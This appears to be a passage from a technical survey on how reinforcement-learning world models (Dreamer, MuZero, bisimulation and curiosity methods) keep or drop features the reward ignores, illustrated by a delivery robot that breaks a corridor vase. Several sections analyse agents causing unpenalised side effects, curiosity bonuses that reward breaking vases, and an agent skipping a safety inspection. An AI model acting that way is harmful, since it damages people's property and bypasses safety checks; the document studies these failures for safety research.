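| The agent can change it | Curtain; position of the parcel | Bird; **vase** |
| The agent cannot change it | Weather; daily bonus | Distant plane; traffic outside |

Side effects that the designers left out of the reward belong in the same cell as the vase, because the agent causes them without changing its score. Wang, Du and colleagues count the bird as noise that a good world model should ignore.

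The method splits the agent's representation into three parts. Part x responds to actions and contributes to the reward. Part y changes by itself and can only add to or subtract from the reward. Part z can depend on everything else, but it affects neither the reward nor the other two parts. Many splits fit the same data, including one that puts everything in x, so training also penalises the information that x carries. The policy receives only x. The bonus can go into y because it adds the same amount on either route. The wet floor has to stay in x, although the robot cannot change it, because its effect on the reward depends on the route.

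The version with all three parts can put the vase in z, which hides it from the policy. A simpler version without z has to keep the vase in x, because y cannot respond to the robot's actions. Wang, Du and colleagues classify the methods as follows.

| Method | Parcel | Vase | Daily bonus | Traffic outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, as in Dreamer | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Exact bisimulation | Kept | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
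| Task Informed Abstractions | Kept | Depends on the image | Kept | Depends on the image |
| Denoised MDP without z | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Denoised MDP with z | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

The main experiments used the version without z, which trained faster and sometimes scored higher. It averaged 598 points over three control tasks with video backgrounds, compared with 407 for Task Informed Abstractions and 228 for Dreamer. Without distractions, Dreamer scored slightly higher, 849 to 801.

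These results provide little evidence about objects like vases, which the agent can change but which don't affect the reward. The researchers classify none of their control tasks as containing anything of this kind, including the running cheetah task, on which they compared the two versions. A second environment, in which a robot arm presses a button on a desk, does contain loose blocks, a handle and other movable objects that don't affect the reward. There the researchers measured the reward and how well the representation captured the arm's joint positions, but they report no separate test of the blocks.

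### Distractions that the agent causes

In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) tested a distraction that, like a vase a robot might knock over, depends on the agent's actions but doesn't affect its reward. They placed coloured squares behind a simulated cheetah, in a pattern determined by the cheetah's last action and the time. The pattern is complicated and fully predictable, but useless for running. They compare it to a person's own shadow.

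Their own method extends DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. It measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the agent's action, then averages the result over each object in the picture, using a separate program to mark out the objects. Reconstruction errors count more for objects with a large effect. The method also discourages the image encoder from storing the agent's last action, which the model already receives directly. The table gives average scores on the cheetah task over three runs.

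| Background | DreamerV3 | Task Informed Abstractions | Denoised MDP without z | Policy-Shaped Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 521 | 774 | 763 | 712 |
| Unrelated video | 244 | 549 | 397 | 409 |
| Pattern set by the agent's actions | 158 | 200 | 7 | 383 |

The Denoised MDP's collapse is consistent with its design, because without z it has to keep whatever responds to actions. A model-free agent, which doesn't have to predict images, scored 565 on the last test. DreamerV3 reproduced the squares very well but blurred the cheetah or painted over it. Reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that a model keeps a small object, and a robot's model could include every poster on the wall but leave out the vase.

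In Policy-Shaped Prediction, errors in the vase's pixels still count a tenth as much as errors in an average pixel, even if the vase has no effect on the robot's actions. Hutson and colleagues include this minimum because an agent with a bad policy would otherwise model only what that policy uses, and might never find a better one. The minimum also means the model is still trained to represent things that don't affect the reward, though a tenth may be too little weight for a small object.

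### Methods from 2026

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces image reconstruction with a comparison between two predictors of the agent's next representation. One predictor receives only the current representation and the action, and the other also receives the full history of observations. If the history improves the prediction, the current representation is missing information needed for it, and training pushes the encoder to include that information. The representation also has to predict the reward. This method achieved the highest average return of those the paper compared on the Distracting Control Suite.

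Freed and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the best encoder merges states only when bisimulation allows it. They add that this does not guarantee the encoder will drop distractions, because an encoder that keeps everything also meets the condition. A limit on how much the representation can hold creates the pressure to drop information, as in rational inattention with a fixed capacity.

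Filtering can also lower performance when there are no distractions. *TaskSense* (2026) reports that its method averaged 490 points with moving backgrounds, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. Without moving backgrounds, it averaged 708, compared with 777 for DreamerV3.

Other recent methods decide what to keep without using the reward. *CF-JEPA* (2026) learns from recordings without rewards, separates what the agent can control from what it cannot, and plans with the controllable part. In principle this keeps the vase, but it may be harder in practice, since Fu and colleagues warn that methods for finding controllable features capture a robot's arm more easily than the object it pushes. In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) keep what stays the same when they alter an image's colours and textures and what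 helps to predict the next step, and a vase could meet both criteria.

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four kinds of information as the Denoised MDP, but its world model keeps and predicts all four. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, this raised the average score from 0.175 to 0.199 on familiar tasks, and from 0.246 to 0.307 when the background, an object or the layout changed. Jha and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance. In entirely new environments, planning was no better than acting at random.

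Jha and colleagues' design could represent the vase in its group of features that are controllable but do not affect the reward. But the planner chooses actions by predicted reward alone, so a robot built this way could correctly predict that its route will break the vase and still take that route. This would be a case of unused knowledge. Jha and colleagues did not check whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions, so it is uncertain whether the robot would make this prediction.

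### Marking the vase as relevant

Designers who care about vases can include them in the reward. With a penalty of 1 point per broken vase, the corridor earns 9 points with a vase and 10 without, so the bisimulation loss starts to separate the two pictures. The Denoised MDP's table now lists the vase as reward-relevant. Alternatively, a written description of the task can determine what the encoder keeps, as in *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). With eight moving decoys in view, that paper's planner kept 84% of the success rate it had without decoys, while the rival methods kept 42%.

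Both approaches work for features that someone has thought of. Shen and colleagues train their encoder on pairs of pictures, one cluttered and one with the decoys removed, so a designer has to decide in advance what belongs in the clean picture. A designer doing this for an office would probably leave out many of the breakable things.

The designer may also realize too late that the vase matters. Fu and colleagues note that their method cannot change what counts as relevant after training. Suppose a vase stands in the corridor on 5% of days, and the owner adds the 1-point penalty after the first breakage but doesn't change the encoder. Ignoring wet floors, a robot whose representation omits the vase earns an average of 9.95 points by taking the corridor and 9.80 by taking the detour. It still does best by always taking the corridor, so it breaks an average of five vases every 100 days. A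 robot that represented the vase could learn to take the detour only on days when the vase is there, and break none.

The benchmarks give researchers little reason to notice this loss. The Distracting Control Suite scores agents only on task reward, and its distractions are things the agent cannot affect. *StarWM* (2026) still uses video backgrounds of this kind. Under this scoring, the robot that avoids only wet floors scores higher than the one that also avoids breaking any vases.

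A driving test by Zhang and colleagues shows why other measurements matter. Its reward gave one point per metre along a motorway and subtracted one point for every 10,000 newton-seconds of impact. The bisimulation agent drove 179 metres on average, and DeepMDP, the method most similar to it, drove 107. But the bisimulation agent's average crash intensity was higher, at 2,673 against 1,958, although part of that may come from driving further.

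## Experiments with auxiliary prediction objectives

Filtering methods remove features that the reward ignores. An auxiliary prediction objective works in the opposite direction: it gives the network something else to predict, so that its representation has to hold more than the reward requires. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, write the combined loss as

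L = L_RL + β·L_aux.

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. L_aux is the error of the extra prediction, and the weight β sets how much that error counts. The agent computes its actions and the extra prediction from the same representation. A small output network called a *head* makes the prediction. Engineers can delete the head after training without changing how the agent acts.

### How the extra loss preserves a feature

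Training moves the network's weights along the negative gradient, the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the update to the shared layers has one term from L_RL and another from β·L_aux. The delivery robot's reward doesn't depend on the vase, so encoding the vase never lowers L_RL, and it raises L_RL if it takes up capacity the robot needs for something else. If a head has to predict whether a vase is there, encoding the vase lowers L_aux.

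Suppose one internal number carries the vase signal with strength u, from 0 for no signal to 1 for a full one. The signal raises L_RL by c·u² because it displaces something useful, and the head's error is (1 − u)². Training then minimises

c·u² + β(1 − u)²,

which gives u = β/(β + c). Without the auxiliary loss, β is 0 and the signal disappears. With β = c it keeps half its strength, and with β = 9c it keeps 90%. A network with plenty of spare capacity has a c close to zero, so even a small β preserves almost all of the signal. Real heads can also amplify a weak signal, so a feature may stay readable at a lower strength than this formula suggests.

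An auxiliary prediction head can shape the shared layers only if its gradient reaches them, and researchers can block that gradient. The head then learns to predict what it can from the representation, as a probe does, but no longer influences what the representation contains. Blocking the gradient from one loss at a time shows how much each contributes.

Nasir and colleagues write that early auxiliary targets in 2016 and 2017 included pixel changes, scene depth and the next observation. Later agents learned to predict their own future representations, and some recent ones predict text descriptions. The choice of target determines whether the world model represents features that don't affect reward, such as the vase.

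| Target | Effect of leaving out the vase | What designers have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of the camera image | The loss rises slightly | Only the images |
| The network's own next latent state | The loss need not rise at all | The images, and a safeguard against trivial solutions |
| Named features | The loss rises if "vase" is on the list | The list, and a correct label for each training example |

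### Image prediction in Dreamer and MuZero

The best-known evidence for pixel prediction comes from DreamerV2. In 2020 it became the first agent to reach human-level scores on a benchmark of 55 Atari games by learning its behaviour purely inside a separately trained world model. That model learned to predict the image, the reward and whether the game was about to end. The policy trained on the model's representation but couldn't alter it.

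In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) blocked the image gradients in one version of the agent and the reward gradients in another. They counted scores within 5% of each other as ties. In the last column, 1 is the human world record, and higher scores count as 1.

| Gradients blocked | Games with a higher score | Games with a lower score | Ties | Mean score |
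|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.25 |
| Image | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Reward | 15 | 22 | 18 | 0.24 |

The agent hardly learned to play without image gradients but played almost as well as before without reward gradients, so the representation got nearly everything the policy needed from the images. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the agent did better at some games without reward gradients because a representation that isn't tied to past rewards generalises better to new situations, but they did not test this explanation.

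The experiment leaves open whether reward can train a good representation. Without image prediction, DreamerV2's representation could learn only from the next reward and the end of the game, and in many games most frames contain neither. MuZero's representation also learns from estimates of later value and from the action probabilities its search produces. It plays Atari well without predicting images, although Hafner and colleagues estimate that its training takes 80 days on one accelerator chip, compared with 10 for DreamerV2.

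DreamerV3 gave a similar result on a more varied set of 14 tasks. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) blocked either the reconstruction gradients or the reward and value gradients, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), reports that the reward and value gradients further improved performance on some of the tasks.

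The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) added a reconstruction loss to MuZero in five environments: a simplified Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three tasks with simulated bodies. The model became slightly more accurate, and early learning was faster in all but one environment, but final performance was largely unchanged.

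Reconstruction did clearly help one version of MuZero, which used search to compute training targets but not to choose actions. On a task that required swinging up a double pendulum, this version had earned no more reward than a random policy, but it began to earn reward when trained with reconstruction. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the model trained without reconstruction was impoverished in a way that made errors build up over imagined steps.

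Reconstruction therefore seems to help most where the other losses provide too little signal for learning the representation. That would explain why it was vital to DreamerV2 and nearly redundant in MuZero. But the MuZero experiment is a weak test of whether reconstruction restores features that do not affect the reward. In the three body tasks, the network reconstructed a description of the body's state, nearly all of which is relevant to moving it. Hamrick and colleagues also compared rewards and did not probe what the extra loss had added to the representation.

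### A vase of four pixels

DreamerV2 shrinks each picture to 64 × 64, or 4,096 pixels. From the far end of the corridor, a vase might cover four of them. If every pixel is equally wrong, the vase accounts for about 0.1% of an unweighted pixel loss. A model of limited size then gains as much from drawing the rest of the picture 0.1% more accurately as from drawing the vase perfectly. Even if leaving out the vase makes its pixels ten times as wrong as the average pixel, they account for only about 1% of the loss.

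DreamerV2's loss also penalizes information that the representation takes from the current image and that the model could not have predicted from memory. This is much like the penalty on attention in rational inattention. Its weight is 0.1 for Atari and 1 for simulated bodies.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the vase is 0.5 brighter than the floor and present half the time. A model that ignores the vase minimizes its error by predicting a shade halfway between the two for the vase's four pixels, so each is always wrong by 0.25. DreamerV2's image loss is half the squared error, which comes to ½ × 4 × 0.25² = 0.125 nats per picture. Recording whether the vase is there takes 0.69 nats. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty for recording it is 0.069 nats, which is less than the 0.125-nat reduction in image loss, so the model should keep the vase. At a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.69 nats,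 so for a single picture the model should drop it.

The model is more likely to encode a vase that stays in view. It can encode the information once and keep it in memory, which reduces the loss on the pictures by a total of 0.75 nats over six pictures, while the penalty is still 0.69. The penalty on the encoder is also weaker in real training than in this calculation. DreamerV2 applies only a fifth of it to the encoder and the rest to the network that predicts the next state. DreamerV3 applies no penalty when the total is below 1 nat per step, so encoding the vase would add no penalty if little else in the picture were new.

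Experiments support the concern about small objects. *FOCUS*, a study of world models for robot arms, found that Dreamer reconstructed a can and a banana as vague blurs, while a model that represents each object separately reproduced them accurately. In the Atari game Video Pinball, the ball is a single pixel, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that this is why DreamerV2 did unusually badly there. The ball affects the score, so if they are right, this kind of training can miss a small feature even when it helps predict reward.

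An agent can sometimes score well even when an important object in the game is small. DreamerV3 scored 940,631 points on Video Pinball, more than MuZero's 775,304. DreamerV3 differs from DreamerV2 in too many ways to attribute the improvement to any one change.

Designers could also give the vase's pixels more weight in the loss. At 100 times the normal weight, four vase pixels would make up about 9% of the loss if every pixel in the image were equally wrong. But someone would then have to mark the vase in the training images, and pixel prediction would lose its main advantage, which is that it doesn't require anyone to list what matters.

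### Predicting a representation instead of a picture

Pixel losses also waste model capacity on moving backgrounds. Several designs from 2024 to 2026 therefore keep Dreamer's world model but remove the reconstruction loss.

*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) replaces DreamerV3's pixel reconstruction with predictions of the current state's value and the action the agent has just taken. Across 20 control tasks with plain backgrounds, MuDreamer averaged 785 points and DreamerV3 averaged 740. Without the two new predictions, MuDreamer's average fell to 505. When driving videos played in the background, the full MuDreamer averaged 517 points, compared with 84 for DreamerV3 and 48 for random actions.

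One of the largest differences between DreamerV3 and MuDreamer came in a task where the agent has to catch a small ball in a cup. With a plain background, they scored 957 and 931. With videos in the background, DreamerV3 scored 28, slightly below the score for random actions, while MuDreamer scored 905. Burchi and Timofte explain that a small object can vanish from a reconstruction when the rest of the image is hard to reconstruct. MuDreamer kept the ball because its value and action predictions depend on it.

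Nothing in MuDreamer's loss would do the same for a vase. The vase doesn't affect the value of any state, and the robot's movement is enough to identify its action. But leaving a feature out of the loss does not always remove it from the representation. Burchi and Timofte trained a separate decoder on MuDreamer's representation, blocking the decoder's gradients from reaching it, and the decoder could still reconstruct scenes with plain backgrounds. When they strengthened the penalty on information, the details of the floor and the agent's shadow sometimes faded to a single colour. Rational inattention predicts this for irrelevant features as the penalty on attention grows, although the evidence comes from inspecting images and not from a systematic probe.

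Hauri and Zenke (2026) used latent prediction in *Dreamer-CDP*. Their network encodes each image as a list of numbers and uses its memory of earlier steps to predict the list for the next image. The loss is low when the predicted and actual lists point in the same direction. The encoder could make prediction trivial by producing the same list for every image. To prevent this, they stopped the gradient from changing the target and trained the predictor faster than the encoder.

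They tested the design on Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The Crafter score is based on how many kinds of achievement an agent can unlock, such as making a tool, with extra weight for rare ones.

| Version | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3, with reconstruction | 14.5% |
| The same design without reconstruction | 3.2% |
| MuDreamer | 7.3% |
| Latent prediction | 16.2% |
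| Latent prediction, reward gradients blocked | 12.7% |

Latent prediction therefore recovered everything the agent lost without reconstruction. Its lead over DreamerV3 was not statistically significant, and it collected less total reward (9.8 against 11.7). These results show that an agent can learn a useful general representation without reconstructing images, and that reward need not provide most of the training signal.

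Latent prediction protects the vase less than pixel prediction does. If the encoder produces the same list whether or not the vase is there, the predictions match their targets just as well, whereas a pixel loss always rises, if only slightly, when the model leaves something out. Latent prediction doesn't force the encoder to drop the vase either, because a motionless object is easy to predict. Whether the encoder keeps it depends on the network's capacity and its other losses. In Pendharkar's experiment, for example, an encoder trained on latent prediction and reward discarded a flickering patch despite having ample capacity.

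### Predicting features that someone has named

The most direct way to keep a feature such as a vase in the representation is to train the network to predict it. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (Zahorodnii, 2025) tested this in Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The input was only the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of 180 rays. A pretrained, frozen encoder compressed these distances to eight numbers, and a network with memory learned to predict the eight numbers for the next time step. Zahorodnii added linear probes for the bird's height, vertical speed and rotation, and included their squared error in the loss with a weight β of up to 64.

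With the probes, the named features became easier to read, and prediction of the next observation improved about as much as it would have from doubling the network's size. Training also became more stable. Among the larger networks, 62.5% completed 500 rounds without breaking down, compared with 10% without the probes.

More surprisingly, features that were not in the loss became more readable than in an untrained network, but only when the probes were part of training. A network might therefore learn something about a feature that its designer forgot to list. However, the game's other features include information about the pipes, which determine the distances that the bird senses, so a network that tracks the bird better can probably locate the pipes better too. The same might not hold for a vase that has nothing to do with the robot's position, and the frozen encoder would first have to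 preserve information about the vase.

Zahorodnii proposes reducing β to zero later in training, since the probes help most at the start. This makes sense if the aim is better prediction, but it could be risky for a safety-relevant feature. In the toy calculation above, the vase signal fades as β falls to zero unless the network can keep it without giving anything else up. Zahorodnii also suggests fitting a robot with cheap extra sensors and training its network to predict their readings. This suits the vase better, and the readings would supply labels without anyone having to write them.

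Nasir and colleagues applied the same approach to a complete agent. Their head outputs five short sentences that state the agent's position, goal, current subgoal, whether its last action brought it closer, and what it is carrying. A program fills in the correct words from the simulator during training, and the policy never receives them as input. The description has 90 words and symbols, but only 24 vary. If a designer added one variable word for the vase, it would be one of 25, or 4% of the part that has to be learned, compared with the vase's 0.1% share of the pixel loss.

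Nasir and colleagues compared this agent with an otherwise identical PPO agent on 60 grid-world tasks that give a single reward at the end. The tasks fell into four groups of 15. Both agents solved the easiest group, and both failed at the hardest. The agent with the descriptions did better on every task in the second group and on 40% of those in the third. Probes on this agent also needed fewer examples to detect whether the target was in view and which subgoal the agent had reached.

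Variants of the agent show that it matters which features the agent is trained to report. In one difficult task, an agent trained to report only its goal and subgoal averaged a return of about 0.1, while one trained to report its position and last action did well. When Nasir and colleagues removed the goal and subgoal from the description, the current subgoal became even harder to read than in plain PPO. Training an agent to report some features can thus make an unreported one harder to read, the opposite of what happened in Flappy Bird.

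The labels are hard to obtain outside a simulator, because a real building doesn't come with a record of where every object is. The program takes the label for progress, unlike the others, from the agent's own value estimates. If those estimates ignore vases, an agent can correctly report that breaking one brought it closer to its goal.

### Why the vase may still break

None of these experiments measured side effects. The Dreamer and MuZero studies measured return or task success, and Burchi and Timofte also tested transfer to background videos that their agents had not seen in training. Zahorodnii measured prediction and readability but did not train an agent on the improved model. Sokoban comes closest to a test of lasting damage, because a player can push a box somewhere it cannot be recovered. But this makes the puzzle unsolvable, so the reward already discourages it.

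An auxiliary loss penalises wrong predictions rather than bad outcomes. It doesn't change the rewards for the two routes, so the agent may only learn to predict a feature its world model had left out, without using that knowledge to choose a route.

A readable description of what an agent represents may not show which of that information affects its actions. Nasir and colleagues present their agent's sentences as an account of what it believes at every step. The head that generates the sentences and the part of the network that chooses actions read the same representation through different weights. The sentence "there is a vase ahead" would be evidence that the robot represents the vase, but an auditor would still have to edit that representation to find out whether it affects the robot's route.

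Better representations could increase the damage at first. A robot that has not learned to leave the depot does not break the vases in the corridor, so if image prediction teaches it to use the corridor in a week instead of a month, it starts breaking them about three weeks sooner. An experiment on side effects would therefore have to compare agents of equal skill or count breakages per delivery.

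The information becomes useful when something else, such as a later penalty for broken vases, gives the robot a reason to use it. Even then, the robot can learn from an auxiliary objective only what appears in the training data. A robot that has never touched a vase has no images of one breaking, so it may learn to recognise vases without learning that they are fragile.

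## Experiments with curiosity bonuses

A *curiosity bonus* can lead a robot to collect pictures that its training data lack, such as those of a vase breaking. It is extra reward for reaching situations that the agent predicts badly or has rarely seen. Training then maximises

r = r_task + β·r_bonus,

where β sets the weight of the bonus. Engineers developed such bonuses mainly for tasks in which reward is so rare that an agent acting at random may never find any.

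In a common version, the bonus is a prediction error. The agent encodes an observation s as a list of features φ(s). From these features and its chosen action it predicts the next list, φ̂(s′), and then compares the prediction with the features of what actually follows:

r_bonus = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

The constant η scales the bonus. As the agent repeats an experience, its predictions improve and the bonus shrinks, so other experiences become relatively more rewarding.

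Engineers could also use this prediction error as an auxiliary loss, which would train the network to reduce the error on data it already has. This changes what the network keeps from its data but not which data the agent collects, so with only the loss, a robot that always takes the detour learns nothing new about the corridor. A bonus changes which data the agent collects by training the policy to go where the error is high. With only the bonus, though, a robot may break several vases and retain little about them. While breaking vases earns a bonus, the vase is a reward-relevant feature and training favors representing it, but that pressure disappears as the bonus fades.

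### Features that identify the agent's own action

The choice of features determines what the agent is curious about. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) point out that an agent that predicts pixels would stay curious about leaves moving in the wind. Their *Intrinsic Curiosity Module* learns its features by training a network to predict, from the features of two successive observations, which action the agent took between them. The leaves' motion doesn't help with this prediction, so training does not favor features that encode it.

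The curiosity module was tested in a maze from the video game Doom that gave a reward only for reaching a goal at least 270 steps away. Without a curiosity bonus, the agent never learned to reach the goal. With the module, it succeeded every time, even when white noise filled 40% of its view. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels could solve the maze without the noise but struggled when the noise was added.

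Pathak and colleagues divide the world into things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that affect it, and things it neither controls nor is affected by. They want the features to cover the first two groups and ignore the third. But the training task only requires the features to capture what helps identify the agent's action. The table applies this narrower criterion to some safety-relevant features of the robot's building.

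| Feature | Relation to the robot | Does it help to identify the action? |
|---|---|---|
| A parcel in the gripper | Controlled | Yes, because it moves when the gripper does |
| A wet floor | Affects the robot | Probably, because a slip changes what a command looks like |
| A vase that the robot knocks over | Controlled | Hardly, because the moving view already shows that the robot drove forward |
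| A leak that starts an hour after the robot hits a pipe | Controlled | No, because it appears too late |
| A person lying ill in a side room | Neither | No |

A feature is therefore most likely to be kept if the action changes it immediately and the rest of the picture doesn't already reveal the action. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) similarly warn in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that these learned features may leave out important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

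The filter applies only to the bonus. In the Doom experiments, the policy had its own network, which received the whole image. A robot built this way could still represent the person in the side room, but it would earn no bonus for learning more about them.

### The noisy television

A coin toss shows a weakness of using prediction error as a curiosity bonus. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. The bonus never fades, so the agent has a reason to keep tossing. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*, after a television that shows random images.

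In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. Agents using features learned by predicting the agent's action collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for agents using features from an untrained network. The researchers suggest that curiosity works in these games because designers lead players towards new things. They also tested agents in a maze, where agents with a curiosity bonus usually found the goal and agents without one never did. Adding a television and a button to change the channel slowed learning drastically, although some agents still succeeded after long training. Features learned by predicting the action give little protection here, because a new picture on the screen is a sign that the agent pressed the button.

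*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced *random network distillation*, which avoids predicting the future. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list. The second network's error, which serves as the bonus, is high for unfamiliar observations and falls as they become familiar. A coin stops earning a bonus once the agent has seen both sides often enough, because each side always produces the same list.

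On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents with this bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for no bonus and 400 for a bonus based on predicting the next observation. The agent with the next-observation bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so the agent could not predict which side of the doorway it would be on.

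But a television showing white noise never repeats a picture, so it always looks unfamiliar. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that random network distillation fails in the same way as raw prediction error when its input includes freshly drawn noise. When the input was the agent's state instead, the agent avoided this failure, but late in training it still spent nearly half its time in the noisy half of the world.

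Another answer is to reward disagreement between models. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five prediction models on different random samples of the agent's experience and used the variance of their predictions as the bonus. For the coin, all five models eventually predict 0.5, so the bonus vanishes even though each model is still wrong on every toss. In a maze with a television, this agent learned to reach the goal faster than one rewarded for prediction error.

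In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) still describe robust exploration around noise as an open problem. They reward the agent for learning progress, measured as the previous model's expected error minus the current model's error. Predictions of noise never improve, so the agent gets no reward for observing it. They tested several bonuses on a car that has to climb a hill, with an extra action that freezes the car and replaces its observations with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited.

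| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error in features that identify the action | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Agents with the disagreement bonus explored the most when there was no noise, and with noise they explored about as much as agents with the learning-progress bonus. Each average comes from five runs, and the results varied considerably between runs.

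*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses a simple machine to prove that a preference for noise can also lead an agent to skip a safety check. The machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off, or it can keep the display, which shows random digits and colours that follow a known rule. Inspection teaches the agent more, because an agent that has inspected can generate the display's random output for itself, while an agent that kept the display cannot conclude from any finite period of silence that the alarm will never ring.

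Under a standard count-based bonus summed over 64 steps or more, every best policy skips the inspection. With discounted rewards, every best policy also skips it under two bonuses for surprising observations and under *empowerment*, which rewards influence over future observations. However, a strictly better explorer always scores higher on total undiscounted information gain if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each one a nonzero initial probability. These results describe ideal policies, and a trained agent might not find them.

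### Twenty-four objectives in one framework

An agent can explore widely without learning a useful world model. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore judged exploration by the models it produced. They put 24 intrinsic objectives (rewards an agent computes for itself) into one framework based on DreamerV3. Nine reward curiosity, four reward reaching rarely visited states (the entropy family), and eleven reward the agent's ability to produce distinguishable results (the competency family). They also trained the representation in three ways: reconstructing the observation, predicting the encoder's next output, and matching its current output.

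Keller and colleagues blocked the bonus's gradients from reaching the world model, and during exploration they also blocked the task reward's gradients. Each objective could therefore shape the model only through the data it led the agent to collect, which separates the effect of a bonus from the effect of an auxiliary loss. After exploration, a separate policy learned each task inside the model, with no task-specific practice in the environment.

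On 25 body-control tasks with joint sensors, many of the objectives performed as well as training directly on the task. On Craftax, a fast version of the game Crafter, the agent saw only images, and the best method reached 51% of the performance of direct training. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to the long chains of steps in the game, such as gathering materials to make a tool.

Curiosity with reconstruction was the strongest combination overall, though no single objective ranked first in every setting. The researchers ranked all the objectives in six settings on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged the ranks of the best four in each family. Curiosity scored 83 with reconstruction, entropy scored 65 with reconstruction, and competency scored 53 with next-output prediction. This method favours curiosity over entropy because it counts only the best four of the nine curiosity objectives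 but all four entropy objectives.

Simple bonuses often did as well as elaborate ones. Keller and colleagues also let the agents practise each task and compared them with agents that started from scratch. Across nine such settings, prediction error in the world model's own features raised the return by an average of 17.7% of the level reached by task training. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which learns separate features, raised it by 12.8%. Proto-RL, an entropy objective, raised it by 25.8%, slightly more than the 23.8% from Never Give Up, a curiosity objective that combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime.

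On Craftax, Never Give Up was clearly the best. After 500,000 steps of practice on the task, its agent scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. But the Never Give Up agent had already explored for 5 million steps, bringing its total to 5.5 million, so exploring first saves steps only if several tasks can share the model.

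Keller and colleagues used Walker, a simulated two-legged body, to test what a world model leaves out when an agent trains on a single reward. One agent trained only to stand, while curious agents explored the same environment for a million steps. New policies then learned to stand, walk and run inside each agent's model. The researchers measured how much better these policies walked and ran than those trained in the standing agent's model, and curiosity produced the largest improvement. With suitable representations, exploration led to control that matched or nearly matched training on the task itself.

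This supports the idea that a single reward narrows a world model partly by narrowing the agent's experience. It does not show how much of the effect comes from experience, because in this framework ordinary task training also lets the reward shape the representation. The experiment also scored models by task performance, so it did not test whether they represented anything that no task rewarded.

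Even broad exploration left gaps in the models. In a simulated kitchen, a model built with random network distillation supported opening the microwave every time, but none of the 24 objectives produced a model that supported opening a hinged cabinet. Only Proto-RL succeeded at operating one of the burners, and it did so in 20% of attempts.

The design of the bonus can also keep curiosity from filling gaps in the world model. In Keller and colleagues' framework, the module that computes the bonus reads the world model's memory, not the camera image. If the memory omits the vase, breaking it produces no surprise and therefore no bonus.

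### Learning that a vase breaks by breaking it

If the robot does represent the vase, the bonus creates the opposite problem. Suppose its model describes the vase as 1 when whole and 0 when broken. The robot has never seen a vase break, so the model predicts 1 after a drive down the corridor. The first breakage gives an error of 1, the largest possible. Suppose also that each breakage halves the error and that η/2 is 4 points. After the 1-point penalty for a broken vase, the corridor earns 9 points plus the bonus on vase days, while the familiar detour still earns 9.8.

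| Breakage | Prediction beforehand | Bonus | Total for the corridor | Total for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 13 | 9.8 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.25 | 9.25 | 9.8 |

The bonus outweighs the penalty for the first two vases. By then the robot has learned that vases break, and the detour is better. A bonus four times as large would make breaking a third vase worthwhile. Without the penalty, the corridor would always earn at least 10 points, so the robot would keep breaking vases even after learning that they break.

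This calculation assumes that every vase breaks in the same way. If the pieces scatter unpredictably, the robot can't learn to predict them, just as it can't learn to predict the noisy television. If the error never falls far enough to bring the bonus below 1 point, the corridor always earns at least 10 points on vase days, and the robot breaks every vase despite the penalty. Bonuses that ignore noise would therefore reduce damage as well as wasted time.

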